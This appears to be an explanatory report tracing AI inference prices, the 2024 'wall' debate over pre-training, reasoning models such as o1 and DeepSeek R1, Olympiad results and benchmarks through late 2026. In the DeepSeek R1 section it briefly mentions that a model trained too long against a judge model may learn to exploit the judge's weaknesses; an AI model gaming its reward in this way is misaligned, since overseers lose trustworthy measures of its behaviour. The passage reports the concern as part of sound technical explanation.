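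Expensive models can also make later ones cheaper. swyx made part of this argument on the podcast when he pointed out that the smallest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models had improved the most over its predecessor. Meta had used its largest model to help train the smallest. He said that a company that wants a good cheap model should first train a big one.

Fanelli's second suggestion also has some merit. GPT-4's level of performance stayed near the top for more than a year, which gave many companies time to match it and compete on price.

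### The bill for a finished task

A customer's bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and the two can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much. At swyx's rate, the price of that capability would have fallen a hundredfold in those eight months.

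This example keeps the task the same, but customers tend to move on to harder ones. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that newer training methods improve models largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs, so harder work needs more computing on every run. Epoch AI agreed that the cost could be high at first but expected it to fall five- to tenfold a year for any given task. If an AI's first success at a large programming job cost $50,000, the same job might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Epoch AI admitted that this could be too hopeful, because small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on benchmarks and are more brittle elsewhere.

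There is still little evidence on the cost of finished tasks. In CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, Benjamin Dichter estimated from measured costs per task that the cost had fallen about thirtyfold over the previous year. Zhu could not establish any fall in the cost per task, but had token counts from only one date and applied them to earlier months. The counts also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to contradict Roodman. None of these figures includes the cost of failed attempts or of having a person check an agent's work.

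Spending on AI has not fallen with its price. Dichter argued that cheaper AI leads people to buy more of it, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported "soaring" spending on AI coding inside OpenAI. An agent uses tokens at every step, and it may read files, run tests and try again many times. If a task needs ten times as many tokens at a tenth of the price per token, the customer saves nothing, though the result may be worth more.

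### The price war, and losing money on purpose

Fanelli thought companies selling models had little power to keep prices up, because their customers were not earning much from the models. He knew of large companies saving $10 million or $20 million a year on dull work such as translating documents, but none making $100 million. He wondered when a model would be so good that its maker could refuse to lower the price.

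For the rest of 2024, he was right about prices. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* listed the Chinese model DeepSeek v2 at $0.14 per million input tokens, 46% less than in late July. By December, according to Willison, OpenAI charged $0.15 for GPT-4o mini, compared with $30 for GPT-4 a year earlier, and Google charged less than $0.04 for its cheapest model. Willison calculated that this model could describe all 68,000 photographs in his collection for $1.68. On Latent Space's year-end episode, swyx said that Google had started a price war among low-end models by making Gemini Flash almost free for personal use. Flash was getting half of all requests on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Fanelli thought prices could fall no further.

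Later, companies rarely needed to cut the price of a model they already sold. Zhu found that existing models became only about 7% cheaper a year in 2025 and 2026, and that nearly all the savings came from new models. Anthropic's revenue shows that customers will now pay a great deal for the best models even though older capabilities cost almost nothing, which is close to the situation Fanelli was waiting for.

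Prices can also fall because sellers accept losses. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the decline came from investor subsidies. None of the price studies can show this, because they use what companies charge, not what they spend.

swyx was in favour of such subsidies. His advice to founders was to build products that lost money now and wait for the cost of AI to come down, which he cheerfully described as "advocating for people to burn VC money". He had Cognition in mind. Devin had brought it publicity and data from users, he argued, and would become profitable to run as models got cheaper.

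The advice depends heavily on the rate. A product that costs ten times as much to run as customers pay for it would break even after four months at swyx's rate, eleven months at Roodman's average, and a year and a half at the rate Roodman and Bye found for older capabilities. It may never break even if the company keeps moving to the newest model to match its rivals. Outsiders can't tell whether the plan worked without knowing Cognition's costs.

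Fanelli gave a safer version of the same idea. The start-up Dropzone investigated security alerts for about $6 each, compared with about $35 for a human analyst. A company that sets its prices against wages can profit from the start and keep the savings when models get cheaper, at least until a competitor undercuts it.

### The year of on-device AI

swyx expected the cheapest AI to run on people's own phones and computers. In the essay's last footnote he called 2024 "the year of on-device AI", naming Apple Intelligence and Google's Gemini Nano among his examples, and predicted that it would make basic inference "too cheap to meter". A model on a phone does have no bill per token, apart from the electricity.

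The technology arrived on time. By December, Willison could run models as good as GPT-4 on a laptop he had bought in 2023, though he didn't run them often because they took up so much of its 64 gigabytes of memory. A much smaller Llama model ran on his iPhone, but he found the film plot it wrote bland. Epoch AI later found that the performance of frontier models reaches consumer hardware within about a year.

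The products were less impressive. Apple began releasing Apple Intelligence in October 2024, with requests too hard for the device sent to Apple's servers. Willison called the features "pretty weak" and complained of notification summaries that misrepresented news headlines. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025. Gemini Nano ran on some phones, but in Chrome it was still mostly an experiment for developers in 2024, and its first stable features for ordinary websites came in 2025. Google's Gemini Flash was a stronger model, available over the internet and almost free, so most people had little reason to run a weaker one on their own devices.

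## Did the models stop improving?

If progress had stopped in 2024, competitors would have caught up and the premium companies charge for new models would have disappeared, along with much of the revenue needed to pay for the data centres. A halt would also have been the kind of disappointment that came before both earlier AI winters.

### Expectations in the summer of 2024

swyx did not expect progress to stop. In a footnote to the Latent Space essay, he took on the argument that AI companies were running out of text for pre-training. A year earlier, he wrote, the best models had trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 had now trained on 15 trillion, the company Hugging Face had released a dataset of the same size, and interns at Apple were working with one of 240 trillion. He added that synthetic data, which models write themselves, was starting to produce models better than the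 ones that had written it. He thought the next versions of Claude and GPT were almost certainly using such data, "with verifiers of course". A verifier is anything that can check an answer, such as a program that runs a piece of code against tests.

Fanelli was less sure, as his question about whether new frontier models were becoming rarer suggests.

swyx's most precise prediction was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had just solved four of the problems perfectly. Their 28 points were one short of a gold medal, and swyx said on the Latent Space podcast that AI would probably win gold the next year.

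He cared more about whether such skill would spread to other tasks. Language models at the time often got wrong which of 9.9 and 9.11 was larger. Researchers had always been able to train special models "to win prizes and do stunts", he said, but the grand prize was a single model that did everything. Fanelli wondered whether it would take a mix of models instead. swyx expected a model like GPT-5 or Gemini 3 to be much better at hard mathematics while still handling everyday requests, though he thought it might be far too expensive for ordinary work.

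### The wall

By the end of 2024, many people in the industry thought pre-training was reaching its limits. For years, labs had improved models predictably by making them larger and training them on more data with more computing power. Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* quoted Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, who said "we've hit a wall on pre-training" at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, a meeting of founders and investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea of a slowdown at the same summit, according to Newcomer's *The great AI wall debate* (2024). Both men had a commercial interest in the question, since Scale AI sold human-made data, much of it for use after pre-training, and Anthropic needed investors to pay for bigger models.

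That December, Latent Space held an Oxford-style debate on the question in Vancouver, during the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The debate was called "Thrilla on Chinchilla" (Latent Space, 2024), after a well-known DeepMind paper on how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. Jonathan Frankle of the software company Databricks argued against scaling and won against Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

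The result is weaker evidence than it sounds. On Latent Space's year-end episode, swyx said that nearly everyone in AI favoured scaling, so he had asked Frankle to play a character. Frankle believed that models could scale further, but swyx still listed him among the speakers who had said that week that pre-training had hit "some kind of wall".

Ilya Sutskever's talk later that week carried more weight, because he had co-founded OpenAI and had done as much as anyone to convince the field that scaling worked. *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024) quoted him as saying that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". Computing power was growing but data was not, he said, "because we have but one internet". swyx had dismissed this argument in July.

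swyx summed up the talk as saying that pre-training had hit a wall, which is stronger than what Sutskever said. Fanelli read it more carefully. He took the point to be that data was growing more slowly than computing, so the method that had brought AI this far would not be enough to take it further. The newsletter issue *AI 90 The Wall* offered a similar guess during the same debate, that scaling was hitting a wall on its own but companies were finding other ways to improve their models, starting with OpenAI's o1.

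### More computing for each answer

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024, six weeks after the podcast. Before answering, o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning in which it can break a problem into steps, notice mistakes and try another approach. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that score well. The extra computation a model uses while answering is called inference-time compute.

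In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the clearest gains were on the AIME, a fifteen-question exam for strong American high school students.

| Model and method | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common answer from 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, 1,000 attempts ranked by a scoring model | 93% |

The jump from 12% to 74% came without more human-written text. The other rows show how much OpenAI could improve a finished model's results by running it more often, and how quickly the computing required grows. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy against computing on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount of computing. The gains were also uneven. People preferred the early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks that were mostly about language.

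swyx thought at the end of 2024 that o1 had widened the gap between closed models and open ones, which anyone can download and run. Fanelli saw a structural reason for this, since a donor can pay once to train an open model but can't pay for the computing behind every later answer. But swyx had also noticed that the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a reasoning model with only about two months' notice, and he wondered how well protected OpenAI's lead was.

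It was poorly protected. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to use and explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how it had trained it. DeepSeek began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which practised on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. A program then checked whether each answer was correct and in the right format, and gave it a reward. DeepSeek scored each answer against the other 15:

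advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. The method therefore works only on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

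DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it how to reason, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The score reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each question. R1-Zero's answers grew longer as it learned to check its work and reconsider, often after writing "wait". It trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, and wrote about 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million in total. This was synthetic data with verifiers, much as swyx had described.

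R1-Zero also mixed English with Chinese, was hard to read and did poorly at general writing. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a second round of reinforcement learning that covered ordinary requests. No program can check whether advice is helpful, so DeepSeek used another model as the judge. It used the judge for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because a model trained too long against such a judge may learn to exploit its weaknesses. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had raised a similar concern about reinforcement learning on subjective tasks.

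### GPT-4.5

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Because it did not reason at length before answering, it was the closest thing to a public test of what additional pre-training could still achieve.

GPT-4.5 knew more than GPT-4o, invented fewer facts and scored about 37% on AIME 2024, roughly three times GPT-4o's score. But OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87%. GPT-4.5 also cost developers thirty times as much as GPT-4o for each input token, and OpenAI stopped offering it to developers in July 2025. Scaling still improved models, but reasoning was a much cheaper way to improve them on many of the hard tasks that customers might have paid extra for.

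### Gold at the Olympiad

swyx's prediction came true in July 2025, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard.

| | DeepMind, 2024 | DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Form of the problems | experts translated them into formal languages | ordinary language | ordinary language |
| Time | two to three days of computation | within the 4.5-hour limit | two 4.5-hour sessions |

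*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's solutions by the rules they used for students. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's solutions, and they had to agree on each score. The model had no tools or internet access. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, the lowest score that earned gold was 35, and 26 of the 630 students scored higher. Willison noted, in a post with the same title as Google's, that both systems had solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth.

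It is less clear whether these were the general models swyx had hoped for. Willison quoted Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and inference-time compute rather than a method made for the Olympiad. Google also used a version of its general model, Gemini, but gave it extra training in proofs, a collection of good solutions, and some hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. Students prepare in similar ways, but this help makes the result less of a test of general ability.

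Both systems were also experimental. In August Google began selling subscribers a lighter version, which by Google's own assessment reached only the bronze standard. In September an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think performed at gold level in the world finals of a university programming contest. Breuer (2025), in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, wrote that the model had solved a problem that no university team solved. So one family of models could now handle both Olympiad mathematics and everyday questions, but the version customers used for everyday questions in 2025 was not the one that won gold.

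### GPT-5 and the return of winter talk

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4, and many users were disappointed. GPT-5 sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and the switch between them malfunctioned on the first day. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but brought it back for paying customers after users protested. The critic Gary Marcus called GPT-5 overdue and underwhelming. A week after the launch, Altman said that investors were overexcited about AI, and commentators again asked whether an AI winter was coming.

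swyx had suggested a way to read such moments on the podcast, where he said that a company whose releases become less and less exciting is showing a red flag. GPT-5 is a good example of how this can mislead. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 since GPT-4, so people who had used those saw only the last of several steps. The research group METR measures the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time, by how long they take a skilled person. Its estimates were about five minutes for GPT-4, an hour and a half for o3 and a little over two hours for GPT-5. That is a modest gain over o3, which had come out four months earlier, and an enormous one over GPT-4.

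GPT-5 was not a test of scaling up pre-training either. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computing power to train it than to train GPT-4.5, because money spent on reasoning was bringing better returns.

Google's Gemini 3 followed in November. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, Sutskever's co-author on the 2014 paper behind his NeurIPS talk, credited the model's improvement to better pre-training and better training afterwards, and saw "no walls in sight". The investor Tunguz, in *Gemini 3 Proves Pretraining Scaling Laws Intact*, treated this as strong evidence that scaling still worked. But he also wrote that Gemini 3 had the same number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) as Gemini 2.5. If so, the improvement did not come from a larger model, and may owe more to better methods or data than to scale. That would fit Sutskever's view, reported in *Highlights from Ilya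 Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that an age of research would follow.

### Was the data running out?

swyx's figures showed how fast companies were using text, which is different from how fast new text was appearing. Going from 1 or 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion in a year is roughly a tenfold increase. Another year like that would have required 150 trillion tokens, and the year after that 1,500 trillion, several times the 240 trillion in the largest dataset he named. That dataset was also raw text from the web, and the researchers who built it kept only about 4 trillion tokens in their best filtered version. Epoch AI had estimated in June 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that models would probably use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

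Sutskever was therefore right about the supply of human text, but whether a shortage would soon stop progress mattered more for a winter, and swyx was right about that. He was also right to mention verifiers, though only in brackets. A model that only copies another model's answers will copy its mistakes too. If a program throws out the wrong answers, the ones that remain are better than what the model usually writes, and the model can improve by training on them.

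Fanelli was more cautious about synthetic data at the end of 2024. He thought people mostly used it to train small models to imitate large ones, and that it was not yet clear whether it would bring the next big step. In mathematics and coding it did within a month, when DeepSeek published R1. But the reinforcement learning used to train R1 did not make pre-training unnecessary. R1-Zero could only learn from problems it sometimes solved, and it could solve some at the start because DeepSeek had pre-trained it on a huge amount of text.

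Companies have also kept making models larger. In Latent Space's *AIE Europe Debrief + Agent Labs Thesis* (2026), swyx said he had considered a theory that models would stop growing at about 2 trillion parameters, but that this was "proving to be wrong", with models of more than 10 trillion now appearing. He still thought the field needed a different scaling law, since nobody could make models another thousand times larger without covering much of the world in data centres. He was more worried about memory. He said the amount of text a model can consider at once had grown from 4,000 tokens to a million in about three years but had then stayed there, and that hardly anyone used the full million.

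He was more hopeful about reinforcement learning. Researchers were using synthetic rubrics, which are marking schemes that a model writes, to train models on tasks that take hundreds of steps. This could extend the method to work that no simple program can check, though a rubric is a less reliable judge than a test that either passes or fails. (By then swyx worked at Cognition, which trains its own models, so he had a stake in this approach.)

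### Where the models stand in late 2026

The strongest evidence that progress continued comes from mathematics. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator without such a subspace. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, reported that a formal version of the proof had passed computer checkers. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, far longer than the afternoon in which a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem.

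Progress on exams has been almost as fast. When Phan and colleagues (2025) published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, the best model answered 8% correctly. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 answered 74.2% correctly in November 2026. The newer model had tools, so the two scores are not perfectly comparable, but tools alone are unlikely to explain a ninefold rise.

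The measure closest to swyx's complaint about products is the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025), which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which means its work was still worse than a professional's on nearly six projects in ten. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.
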